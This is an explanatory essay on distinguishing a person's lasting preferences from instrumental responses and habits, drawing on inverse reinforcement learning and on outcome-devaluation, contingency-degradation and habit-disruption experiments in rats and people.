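# Telling a person's lasting preferences from habits and responses to one setting

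## The problem and the terms it needs

Psychologists and economists have long tried to use people's behaviour to work out what they want. Engineers in artificial intelligence now face the same problem when they build systems that watch a person and then act on her behalf. It is difficult because the same behaviour can have several causes. A person may do something because she wants it for its own sake, because it gets her something else in her present circumstances, or because she has done it so often that she no longer decides. Anyone who has to serve her in new circumstances needs to know which of these causes is at work.

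A woman who cycles to work every day may enjoy cycling, or she may want to avoid the fee at the office car park. She may also have had a reason once, but now take the bicycle because it is in the hall when she leaves at eight. If she enjoys the ride, she has a *terminal preference* for it, which means she wants it for its own sake, whatever means a setting offers. Cycling to avoid the fee is an *instrumental response*, behaviour she chooses because in this setting it leads to something else she wants. Taking the bicycle because it is there is a *habit*, which familiar cues trigger and which can continue after she has stopped wanting its result. The *setting*, or environment, consists of the external situations that can arise, the things she can do in them, and the consequences of doing them.

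She rides from Monday to Friday in all three cases, so watching her on those days will not reveal her reason, but two changes in her circumstances would.

| Why she cycles | Parking becomes free | She moves house, and parking still costs money |
|---|---|---|
| She enjoys it | She continues | She continues |
| She avoids the fee | She stops | She continues |
| She does it by habit | She continues | She lapses |

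We need both changes to distinguish enjoyment, habit and thrift, because free parking identifies only the woman who was saving money and the house move only the one acting out of habit.

The table is idealised. Real people have mixed reasons. A woman who half enjoys the ride and half resents the parking fee may cycle three days out of five once parking is free. A move can make even a keen cyclist stop if it puts her fifteen miles from the office or takes away the riverside path that was the only part she liked. The last row also holds only if the habitual cyclist has no other reason to ride. If the move makes her think about her commute again, she may notice the parking fee and go back to cycling.

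### Why the difference shows only in a new setting

Suppose the woman has a household robot that wheels her bicycle to the door each morning because it has learned that she always takes it. The robot is right every day, and would be under any of the three explanations. Copying her past behaviour works as long as the setting stays the same. Once the car park becomes free, the robot will still be right if she enjoys cycling, but wrong if she was cycling to save money. It could not have worked out which was true from its record of past mornings.

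*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) opens with a similar case. Alice has an AI assistant that learns what she likes from her choices, and she picks vegetables over ice cream. She may dislike sweet food, or she may like it but be looking after her health. Both explanations predict this choice, and their predictions differ only when the menu offers something both sweet and healthy.

### Rewards, values and the rest of the vocabulary

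Researchers usually state the problem in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the usual notation for its parts.

- A *state*, s, is the situation at one moment: the woman is at home on a workday morning with £20 in her purse.
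- An *action*, a, is something she can do in a state, here cycling or driving.
- The *dynamics*, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that state s′ comes next if she takes action a in state s. Driving takes her to the office with £4 less.
- A *policy*, π(a | s), is the rule by which she picks actions: the probability that she takes action a in state s.
- A *reward function*, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to each step, according to how good that step is in itself. Simpler versions look only at the state, or at the state and the action.
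- The *discount factor*, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ.
- The *value function*, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], is the total discounted reward she can expect from state s onward under a given policy, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on.
- *Inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, runs the usual problem backwards: from the dynamics and a record of behaviour, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), …, infer R.

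The reward function formally represents terminal preferences, so it should stay fixed when the person moves from one setting to another. The value function changes with the setting because it depends on the dynamics, which determine what is likely to happen next.

Suppose the woman dislikes spending money and mildly dislikes the effort of riding, and nothing else about the commute matters to her. Her reward is −1 for each pound spent and −1 for each ride. Parking costs £4 a day, and the discount factor is 0.9 per working day. When she stands on her doorstep in the morning, the value of riding every day is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, which comes to −10, and the value of driving every day is −40, so she rides. If parking becomes free, the best value she can expect from the same doorstep rises from −10 to 0 and she drives, although her reward function hasn't changed. If she instead enjoyed riding,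 with a reward of +2 per ride, she would cycle with or without the fee.

A learner that confuses the two functions will predictably mistake a means for an end. While the fee lasts, the thrifty woman is 3 better off each morning if she rides instead of driving (the £4 she keeps, less 1 for the effort). If her robot stores that 3 as a liking for bicycles and still relies on it on the day parking is free, it will bring her the bicycle when she would rather drive, by a margin of 1.

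The reward function stays fixed only if it is defined over the right things. If the list had said "−4 for driving", it would have needed rewriting when the car park dropped its fee, because the fee is a fact about the car park and belongs in the dynamics. An entry of −1 per pound has the same defect over a wider range of settings. The woman wants money for what it buys, so the entry is safe only across settings where a pound buys roughly the same things. How far one has to trace her preferences back towards terminal ones therefore depends partly on how different the new settings will be.

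### Where the distinction comes from

Greek philosophers already used money as a stock example of something that is only a means. In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates whether there are goods that we welcome for their own sakes, such as harmless pleasures that lead to nothing further. He contrasts these with physical training, medical treatment and ways of making money, which are burdensome in themselves but chosen for what they bring. God and the Good Life's *Why Be Good?*, a teaching text on the passage, uses the modern labels "intrinsic" and "instrumental". Glaucon also allows for goods that people welcome both for their own sakes and for what they bring.

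Aristotle made the same division in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. We choose wealth and flutes as means to something else, happiness always as an end, and honour, pleasure, intelligence and virtue as both. He argued that the goods in the last group are partly ends because we would choose them even if they brought no further advantage. Free parking puts the cyclist to the same test by removing the further advantage of riding. Aristotle's test doesn't account for habit, which would also keep her riding after that advantage was gone.

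Another way to find an end is to keep asking why. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), for example, helping people in need is good because satisfying their needs is good, and that is good, perhaps, because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing is just good. The entry is about what is good, but a terminal preference is only about what somebody wants, and people can want worthless or harmful things for their own sake. A learner that has to predict their choices must count those wants too.

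The terms "terminal" and "instrumental" are common in writing on AI. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, connects them to the mathematics of decisions. In its example, a man wants chocolate, so he wants to drive to the supermarket, so he wants his car keys in his pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. His terminal wish for chocolate stayed the same, while the instrumental wishes that depended on it changed. Formally, utility belongs to outcomes, while expected utility belongs to actions and depends on what the agent believes will follow from them. Reward and value function differ in much the same way.

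The essay ties instrumental value to beliefs, which qualifies the table of the cyclist's reasons. A woman who cycles to avoid the parking fee stops when she *learns* that parking is free. Until then she will keep cycling, and an observer who knows about the change may wrongly conclude that she enjoys it.

Psychology also uses the terms "terminal" and "instrumental", but in a different sense that is easy to confuse with the one used here. *Values Theory and Research* describes the Rokeach Value Survey, in which people rank eighteen "terminal values", which are desired end states such as freedom and equality, and eighteen "instrumental values", which are modes of conduct such as honesty and politeness. The survey classes honesty as instrumental even for someone who would be honest however much it harmed her. In the sense relevant to the cyclist, she has a terminal preference for honesty.

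Not everyone accepts that the line between means and ends is sharp or stable, since things first wanted as means can become ends. The distinction is still useful to a learner wherever a person would act differently depending on whether they wanted something as a means or as an end.

### The case for learning rewards

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. According to an introduction on the forum LessWrong, one motive was that the reward functions of people and animals can't be seen directly and have to be reconstructed from behaviour. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they argued that the reward function,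 rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable ...". *Transfer* means using what one has learned in one setting to choose well in another.

Arora and Doshi explain that a policy lists what to do in each state but not why. If the dynamics change even slightly, for example because actions fail more often, some entries in the list become wrong, and the list offers no straightforward way to find and revise them. A reward function still applies after the change, so the learner can combine it with the new dynamics to compute a new policy. If the new setting contains new states, the learner has to extend the reward function to cover them, but this is likely to be less work than discarding the policy and starting again.

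When the fee disappears in the cyclist's case, a robot that scores each pound spent and each bicycle ride at −1 can work out that she will now want the car, but a robot with only the policy "take the bicycle" has no basis for changing its choice.

This argument shows why the reward function would be better to have, but it is hard to identify. Ng and Russell warn in the same abstract that a large set of reward functions will fit any one observed policy. For example, the thrifty woman and the keen one behave identically for as long as the fee lasts. The word "optimal" in the definition raises another problem, because IRL assumes that a person is at least approximately good at getting what she wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call this a big limitation where people are still learning how to act in their environment. Habit also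 makes the assumption doubtful. The habitual cyclist learned her policy long ago and has stopped checking it against her preferences, but a method that takes all behaviour to be near-optimal will still interpret her daily ride as serving a preference.

### Changing one thing at a time

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of a system that leaves the rest alone. The two changes in the cyclist's table are useful to the extent that each is an intervention. If her employer drops the parking fee for a month and changes nothing else, then a change in her behaviour that month very probably comes from the fee. Comparing her with colleagues who already park free would be much weaker evidence, because they may be senior staff who live further out, and distance could explain why so few of them cycle.

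Researchers who work with simulators and robots can change the environment at will. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates a task, while the expert's reward function stays the same. A robotics laboratory can easily alter the friction or mass of objects on a table, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, so it helps to choose the most informative alterations. With well-chosen dynamics, their method learned an equally transferable reward from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

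Their theory, however, assumes that the expert acts optimally under whatever dynamics the learner picks (an extension covers experts who fall somewhat short). An optimal expert replans every time. If the fee ends and the woman keeps cycling, a learner that makes this assumption will conclude that she likes to cycle, without considering the bottom row of the table.

Moving house is a poor intervention by comparison. It belongs in the table because it disturbs the cues that set off a habit, but it also changes the length of the ride, the hills and the neighbours, and the woman chose it herself. If she picked the new house because it stands on a cycle path, her plan to ride partly caused the move. Dropping the parking fee is closer to a clean test of habit, at least for a woman who began cycling only to save money and never came to like it. The cues remain, since the bicycle is still in the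 hall at eight o'clock, but her reason for taking it is gone. Psychologists have run the same kind of test in the laboratory, with food in place of the parking fee.

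## The devalued food test in rats and people

A hungry rat in a small chamber presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. After a few sessions it presses steadily. It may be pressing to get the pellet, or the sight of the lever may now be enough to make it press, whether or not it still wants pellets. In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the *outcome devaluation test* to find out which. They made the food unappealing to the rat and checked whether it kept pressing.

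De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reason in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that spoiling the food can directly reduce pressing only if the rat knows that the lever brings pellets and judges pellets by what it wants now. Psychologists call behaviour that meets both conditions *goal-directed*. This is the same as the instrumental response in the cyclist's case. If the rat presses as hard as ever for food it no longer wants, psychologists class the pressing as a habit.

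Experimenters first train a rat to press a lever for food, because a change in the food's value can guide its pressing only if it has learned what the lever does. They then make the food less desirable while the lever is out of reach. If the rat pressed, ate and fell ill, it would learn something about pressing itself, which could weaken a habit too. Experimenters can devalue the food by letting the rat eat until it is full, or by injecting it after it eats with lithium chloride, which makes it sick. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) gives a typical procedure. The rats had worked for food pellets and a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution, and the experimenters turned each animal against one of the two. Each rat had fifteen minutes with that food followed by an injection of lithium chloride, and on another day fifteen minutes with the other food followed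 by a harmless injection of salt water. It went through this cycle five times with no lever available.

Finally, the experimenter returns the lever, but pressing it produces nothing, which psychologists call testing *in extinction*. If pressing still delivered the devalued pellets, they would punish every press, and even a pure habit would soon fade. In the rat study *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), animals that had learned to find sugar pellets sickening pressed as much as animals that still liked them when no pellets came. Once the lever delivered pellets again, the first group pressed clearly less, so this second test alone would not have revealed the habit.

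Rats press the lever less when no food comes, even if they still want the food, so the experimenter needs to compare their pressing with that of rats whose food has not been devalued, or with the same rat's pressing for a second food it still wants. The experimenter also has to check that the devalued food has lost its appeal. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013), rats kept pressing the lever after the nausea treatment, but they went to the food tray less often than rats whose food had not been devalued, which showed that they had lost interest in the food.

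Adams and Dickinson found that after moderate training, rats pressed a lever less for a food they had turned against than for one they still wanted, so their pressing was goal-directed. Later work by the same group, beginning with a 1982 paper by Adams, found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing for a food they had turned against.

A rat that enjoyed pressing the lever would also keep pressing after the food was devalued, like the keen cyclist. This seems unlikely, because the rat would have to start enjoying it somewhere between moderate and long training. It is more likely for a bored student pressing a key.

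### Changing the link instead of the food

Free parking does something slightly different to the thrifty cyclist from what bad food does to the rat. She still wants her money when the fee goes, but riding has stopped saving her any. To devalue her outcome, someone would have to leave her a fortune. The free car park corresponds to a companion test, *contingency degradation*, in which the food stays as good as ever and the experimenter weakens or reverses the connection between action and food. The usual measure of that connection is

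ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a version with coins. During training, pressing a key in any given second earned coins with probability 0.6 and doing nothing earned none, so the difference, ΔP, was 0.6. For the test, they kept the probability for pressing at 0.6 but raised the probability for doing nothing to 0.9, which made ΔP −0.3. Each press now lowered the player's expected earnings. A player who tracks the consequences will stop pressing, while one with a habit will keep responding to the cue.

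The player can discover the new rule only by playing, so this test lacks the protection that extinction provides. It may also depend on different parts of the brain. Molinero and colleagues cite experiments in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures could not adjust to a changed contingency but still responded normally to devalued food.

### What a habit might consist of

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan used reinforcement learning to explain why long practice should make an action insensitive to the current value of its result. An animal can judge what an action is worth by planning, using a model of where each action leads and how good the result would be now, or by looking up a stored average of how rewarding the action has been. Researchers call planning *model-based* and the use of stored averages *model-free*. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*,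 planning takes a lot of computation but can adapt rapidly when the environment changes, while stored values take little computation but stay out of date until the animal has experienced the consequences of its old policy.

Suppose that every second press brings a pellet, and that a pellet is worth 2 to a hungry rat. A rat that plans values a press at 0.5 × 2 = 1. A rat that relies on stored values keeps a number, Q, and updates it after each press:

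Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where r is the reward that the press brought and α, between 0 and 1, is the speed of learning. Over many presses Q also settles around 1. Now the experimenter makes pellets sickening, so that one is worth −2. The planning rat's figure drops to 0.5 × (−2) = −1 before it has touched the lever again, and it leaves the lever alone. In the other rat Q is still 1. During extinction r is 0 on every press, so Q sinks slowly towards 0, but it sinks just as slowly in a rat whose pellets are still good. The experimenter therefore finds no difference between the two, as with the overtrained rats. The household robot that stored a 3 for bicycles made the same mistake.

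*Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* reports that Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain gives control to whichever method is less uncertain. Early in training, that is usually planning, because the stored average is based on few presses. After long training, it is usually the stored average, and the rat no longer changes its behaviour when the food is devalued.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, object that psychologists traditionally meant something simpler by a habit, a behaviour that a stimulus sets off directly, without the animal evaluating anything. In their model, an action grows stronger merely because the animal has recently taken it. The model reproduces persistence after devaluation and after contingency degradation, as well as the tendency to repeat choices in tasks that offer the same options again and again. In a later chapter,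 Miller, Ludvig and colleagues connect this view with William James and other early writers, and with recent psychologists who hold that repetition forms habits whether or not the action paid off.

The devaluation test can't distinguish between the two accounts. Under both, people respond to past rewards instead of current goals, as the editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021) points out. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) therefore varied how often people made a response separately from how much reward it earned. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and these habits were largely unrelated to measures based on stored value. De Wit and colleagues mention two earlier studies with similar results. People who relied more on planning in a standard decision task also adjusted better after devaluation,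 but the strength of their model-free learning didn't predict how well they adjusted. This may be a result of how the devaluation test works, though, if it mostly measures how well people plan.

The difference would matter to a learner trying to work out what someone wants. If a habit is a stored value, it preserves an average of how good the action used to be for her, and the learner might recover an old preference from it. If it is value-free, its strength shows only how often she did the action, and the learner needs other evidence of why she started.

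Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, question whether two separate systems are needed. Their simulated rat uses a model to predict the next few steps and a stored estimate for everything after them. They gave it between 1 and 40 training sessions, then changed the food's value from 1 to −1. The longer the rat had trained, the less it reacted to the change, even though its learning parameters stayed the same throughout. They attribute this to the model of the next few steps becoming accurate early, while the stored estimate took many sessions to build up and gradually gained influence. The simulation shows that one system could produce this pattern, but not whether real rats work that way.

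### A mouse on ice, and a definition of an agent

Both laboratory tests change the consequences of an action and measure whether behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper illustrates this with a mouse, though the definition is meant to help recognise agents in analyses of AI safety.

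The mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the chance is 0.3, so it goes right. If the experimenters reverse the odds on the cheese, these two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75. The mouse is an agent because its choice depends on these facts. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

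Kenton and colleagues add a test for whether an agent wants something for its own sake. To test this for the mouse's position, the experimenter makes the cheese turn up regardless of where the mouse stands, makes sure the mouse knows this, and then changes how slippery the ice is. A mouse that liked the right-hand square itself would still adjust its steps to the ice, while a mouse that wanted the square only as a way to get cheese would have no reason to.

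Because the devalued food test has no such second stage, it can show that a rat presses for the pellet, but not whether the rat wants the pellet for its taste or its energy. Even the causal test is limited to the variables in the model. The three-squares model has no variable downstream of getting the cheese, so the test classifies getting the cheese as terminal.

The proof that the method finds the right agents and goals needs strong assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally after every change the experimenter makes and tells it about, which rules out habit. The paper comes closest to discussing habit in its thermostat example. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will behave as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that produced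 it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI policies once training has stopped.

During the few minutes of extinction, when no food arrives, an overtrained rat behaves much like the thermostat. If it gets more time and the devalued food arrives again, it learns to press less. Whether its pressing passes the test therefore depends on how much time and experience the experimenter allows it.

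### The search for overtrained people

In 2009, Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty adapted the rat experiment for people in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*. Thirty-two volunteers fasted for at least six hours, then lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons for M&Ms and corn chips. An abstract picture on a screen showed which food they could earn. Each second there was a one-in-ten chance that a reward became available, and the next press collected it. The team chose this schedule because rats form habits faster under it. Half the volunteers had two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other half had twelve sessions over three days. Each person then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the scanner for three minutes, during which presses earned nothing.

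The one-day group pressed less for the food they had eaten their fill of. The three-day group kept pressing for it, although their liking for it had fallen just as much. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (F = 7.9, p < 0.05) with or without one outlier whom the team excluded from the main analysis. The result closely matched the rat findings, but each group had only about sixteen people.

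Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor against an influence of training on people's response to devaluation. A value of 4 means that the data were four times as likely if longer training made no difference as if it did, and a value below 1 means that they were more likely if it did.

| Experiment | People | What they worked for or avoided, and how it lost its value | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect |
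|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Shocks to the wrists; experimenters disconnected one side | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.8 |
| 1B | 72 | Loud noises; experimenters removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.7 |
| 2 | 43 | Coins; experimenters announced that some now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.0 |
| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and corn chips; people ate their fill of one | 1,897 or 8,642 presses on average | 4.0 |
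| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn; people ate their fill of one | 2,105 or 11,407 presses on average | 3.7 |

In all five experiments, people responded less for whatever had lost its value. In the first, avoidance responses fell by 74 percentage points on the disconnected side and by 2 on the live side. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training (p = 0.062), but its most heavily trained group adjusted as well as its least trained group.

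The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, but with the volunteers outside a scanner. De Wit and colleagues wonder whether the noise and stress of the original scanner helped habits form. They also note that the overtrained rats had one lever and one food, while people switched between two buttons, and that rats choosing between two responses stay goal-directed even after long training. Three days may also be too short for a habit to form. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) argues that laboratories cram practice into a few long sessions in an unfamiliar room, whereas everyday habits form over weeks or months in familiar places.

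Molinero and colleagues used the contingency test instead, in three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 participants. They registered their predictions in advance. Each person practised with two cues over three days, one of them four times as much as the other. The task then changed so that it was better not to press. In the first experiment, people had pressed in about 90 per cent of seconds before the change. Afterwards, they pressed in 38 per cent of seconds for the overtrained cue and 36 per cent for the other. When the team compared only the first test each person took, they found weak evidence of a habit (p = 0.062). They designed the third experiment to be large enough to confirm the effect, but did not find it (p = 0.38).

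The participants who did keep pressing tended to be those who still believed it earned them coins. They were wrong, but their pressing was goal-directed given what they believed. The same is true of the cyclist who keeps riding without having heard that the car park is free.

Molinero and colleagues raise a related doubt about an earlier study, in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than others after the link between pressing and reward had weakened. Because the link was still positive and pressing carried no penalty, the best policy was to press as fast as possible, so the result does not necessarily show a habit.

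### Habits that appear when people are rushed

Practice does make people more likely to repeat an old response, but mainly when they have little time to think. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which response went with each of four stimuli, either in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. With only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, people who had practiced for four days gave the old response more often than people who had practiced for one session. When they had longer to prepare, the extra practice made no difference.

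Other groups have found the same pattern. David Luque and colleagues gave people half a second to respond on each trial after a devaluation. Those with more training were slower to switch to the right response, but this delay vanished when they had four seconds. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people alternated between two sets of learned behaviours. Overtraining biased them towards the more practised set when they responded after about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds.

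De Wit and colleagues also hurried people in two of their tests and found no effect of training. In the Amsterdam replication, people who saw each picture for only 0.8 seconds still pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other. These results may differ from Hardwick's because Hardwick's participants had to replace an old response with a new one, whereas de Wit's only had to hold back. Yue Du and Adrian Haith have argued that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more easily than starting one. If so, the standard devaluation test, which a person passes by not pressing, is a poor way to detect human habits.

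These experiments suggest that practice can build a habit and that people can usually override it if they have a few seconds. An observer who could time someone's choices would therefore have some reason to treat the slower ones as better evidence of what that person wants.

### Gold that costs money

Two other teams explained the missing effect of training differently. Eva Pool and colleagues repeated Tricomi and colleagues' experiment at several sites, and Rani Gera and colleagues repeated it inside a scanner. Neither found that three days of training made people less sensitive to devaluation than one day did. But in both the one-day and three-day groups, most people had barely adjusted to the devaluation, and a minority accounted for the average drop in responding. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so readily that one day of training is enough. If most people had already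 formed the habit by then, two more days could add little.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of those people still wanted the food. Someone who has eaten crisps until she is full knows she will be hungry again, and she doesn't have to eat what she earns before then. She may press to have some for later, or because she thinks a high score is the point of the experiment, or because pressing is less dull than sitting still. She may also have stopped eating before she was full, to get the session over with. The analysis would classify her pressing as a habit in any of these cases, even though she is pursuing a goal.

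The researchers replaced the food with money. They recruited 123 students at the University of Málaga and excluded 16 who failed to learn which picture went with which reward. The remaining 107 pressed keys to earn diamonds and gold bars, which counted equally towards a payment of up to €15. One group of 55 did two blocks of training on one day, and the other 52 did twelve blocks over three days. A message then announced a crisis in which gold would reduce their money from then on. The test followed immediately, with no rewards and no feedback about earnings.

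People cut back sharply on gold and kept pressing for diamonds, and the amount of training made no significant difference (p = 0.166). To sort individuals, the team used the same index as Pool and Gera:

(change in pressing for the valued reward) − (change in pressing for the devalued reward).

Someone who keeps pressing at the old rate for both gold and diamonds scores about zero, while someone who stops pressing for gold but keeps pressing for diamonds scores high. The analysis put 71 people in a group that clearly adjusted and 36 in a group that adjusted less. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had wrongly predicted a single goal-directed group. But most people in the smaller group had adjusted to some degree, and the group's average score was about as high as that of people the earlier studies had classed as sensitive to the outcome.

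People who trained longer tended to adjust better, the opposite of what habit theory predicts. Forty of the 52 people who trained for three days were in the group that clearly adjusted, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one day. The researchers suggest that the extra practice made people less confused by the announcement about gold.

They also looked at how well the devaluation had worked on each person. Those who adjusted least rated gold as more pleasant than the others did, though it now cost them money. Across all participants, people with a wider gap between their ratings of diamonds and gold tended to have changed their pressing more (ρ = 0.32). The team reanalysed the original data from the food experiments and found the same relation between loss of liking for the food and change in pressing, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. The sorting method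 was also flawed. In the Málaga data, it classed some people as insensitive who had never pressed for gold during the test, because they had pressed so little to begin with that their scores could hardly change.

These correlations are modest, so much of the persistence must have had other causes. The team had not planned the reanalysis in advance, and ran no comparison group that ate a real food until full. Even so, the results make it hard to treat persistence alone as proof of a habit. Someone who keeps working for something that has supposedly lost its value may be acting from habit, or may still have a reason that the experimenter failed to remove. A learner that mistakes the second case for the first will discard a real preference.

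### The case for habits within a day

Some evidence still supports the view that the food task creates habits in a single day. De Wit and colleagues also found that people kept pressing for food they had eaten their fill of, most strongly in their two replications, and they accept that this is consistent with habit. On average, the satiety treatment worked in Pool's and Gera's studies, since people rated the food they had eaten as less pleasant. In the reanalysis by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, hunger fell substantially both in people who adjusted and in people who didn't, and the size of the fall did not predict who would adjust. The money version also changed more than the strength of the devaluation. People were told that gold was now bad, whereas in the food version they are left to feel the change, and an explicit warning may prompt them to think before they press. Vázquez-Millán and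 colleagues respond that Hardwick and Luque also changed the rules by instruction and still found habits.

Their main objection to the idea that a habit can form in one day is theoretical. If repetition builds habits, one day of practice should produce a weaker habit than three days would, and a good test should detect the difference. A habit that reached full strength within an hour would also be a disadvantage, since it would fix people's behaviour before they knew whether their circumstances were stable.

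The link between liking and pressing could reflect habit as well as a continuing desire for the food. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts people to work for that reward. The cue still had this effect after weak devaluation, such as eating one's fill, but strong devaluation largely disrupted it. Eder and Dignath favour the idea that people hold back a habit when the effort seems worth it. On that view, someone who has gone slightly off crisps might press out of habit because stopping herself isn't worth the effort, whereas someone who stands to lose money would make the effort. The first person would show the same correlation between liking and pressing as someone who still wants the crisps.

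Time pressure might distinguish between the two explanations. If people eat their fill of one food and then have to respond within half a second, they should be less able to suppress a habit of pressing for that food, and should press for it more often after three days of training than after one. People who press because they want crisps for later should do so at any speed, however long they have trained.

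## What people keep doing after they move

When people move house, researchers can see what happens to habits that took years to form. They can treat the move as a *natural experiment*, a change that researchers didn't arrange but that works somewhat like an intervention. Unlike the devalued food test, a move changes a person's surroundings while she still wants much the same things. If she then drops an old routine, her old surroundings may have kept it going.

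### Students who changed university

Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, followed 115 students who transferred to Texas A&M University. About 70 per cent moved to a new community, and the rest came from nearby colleges. The students filled in one questionnaire about a month before the semester and another four weeks into it. They reported how often they exercised, read the newspaper and watched television, where and with whom they did so, and how strongly they intended to do each at the new university.

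The researchers scored the strength of each habit at the old university by multiplying how often the student did the activity (0 to 3) by how stable the circumstances were (0 to 3). A student who ran nearly every day on the same track scored 9, while one who ran as often but rarely in the same place scored 3. The multiplication reflects the theory that repetition builds a habit only if the surroundings repeat as well. When the researchers used frequency alone, the predicted effect appeared only for newspaper reading, and only when they looked at whether other people were present.

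They measured the change in circumstances in four ways: the student's own rating of how much had changed, the location, the presence of other people, and whether roommates did the same activity. Location meant a type of place, such as home or a friend's house, so a student who watched television at home before and after the transfer counted as staying in the same location.

The team ran twelve analyses, covering four measures for each of three activities. Seven gave the predicted pattern, one of them only marginally. Strong habits persisted where the relevant circumstances stayed the same and weakened where they changed, while weak habits were affected much less. Location mattered for exercise and television, and company mattered for newspaper reading. Students with a newspaper habit read less when they lost companions and also when new ones joined them, so losing pleasant company can't be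 the whole explanation.

In three of the seven analyses, the change also affected whether students did what they intended. The table shows, in units of roughly one standard deviation, how much more often students did an activity for each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale.

| Activity, and what changed | Strong habit, little change | Strong habit, more change | Weak habit, little change | Weak habit, more change |
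|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise (circumstances overall) | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Television (location) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Newspaper (roommates' reading) | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Students who had a strong television habit and still watched in the same kind of place watched about as much whether they intended to or not. Those who had changed location behaved more like students who had never had the habit.

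The transfer also changed some intentions. On average, students intended to watch less television and to read the newspaper more, presumably because the new university had a popular student paper. But intentions changed about as much in students with weak habits as in those with strong ones, so the change in intentions can't explain why strong habits were disrupted more.

An intention also differs from a terminal preference. A student who wants to be fit may intend to run at one university and swim at another that has a better pool. When a habit breaks and the student acts on intention instead, a learner no longer has to account for the habit, but still has to separate what the student wants for its own sake from what the new campus makes convenient.

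### Stale popcorn at the cinema

A transfer changes many things at once. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) changed much less, and for only 15 minutes. They recruited 98 people before a film at a campus cinema and showed them trailers there. They recruited another 60 with flyers and showed them music videos in a nearby meeting room. Everyone received a box of popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old, and the researchers weighed the boxes before and after. They measured habit by asking how often people ate popcorn at the cinema.

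People liked the stale popcorn less, whatever their habits. In the cinema, those with weak popcorn habits ate 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale. Those with strong habits ate only 10 points less, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). In the meeting room, people with strong habits ate 23 points less when the popcorn was stale.

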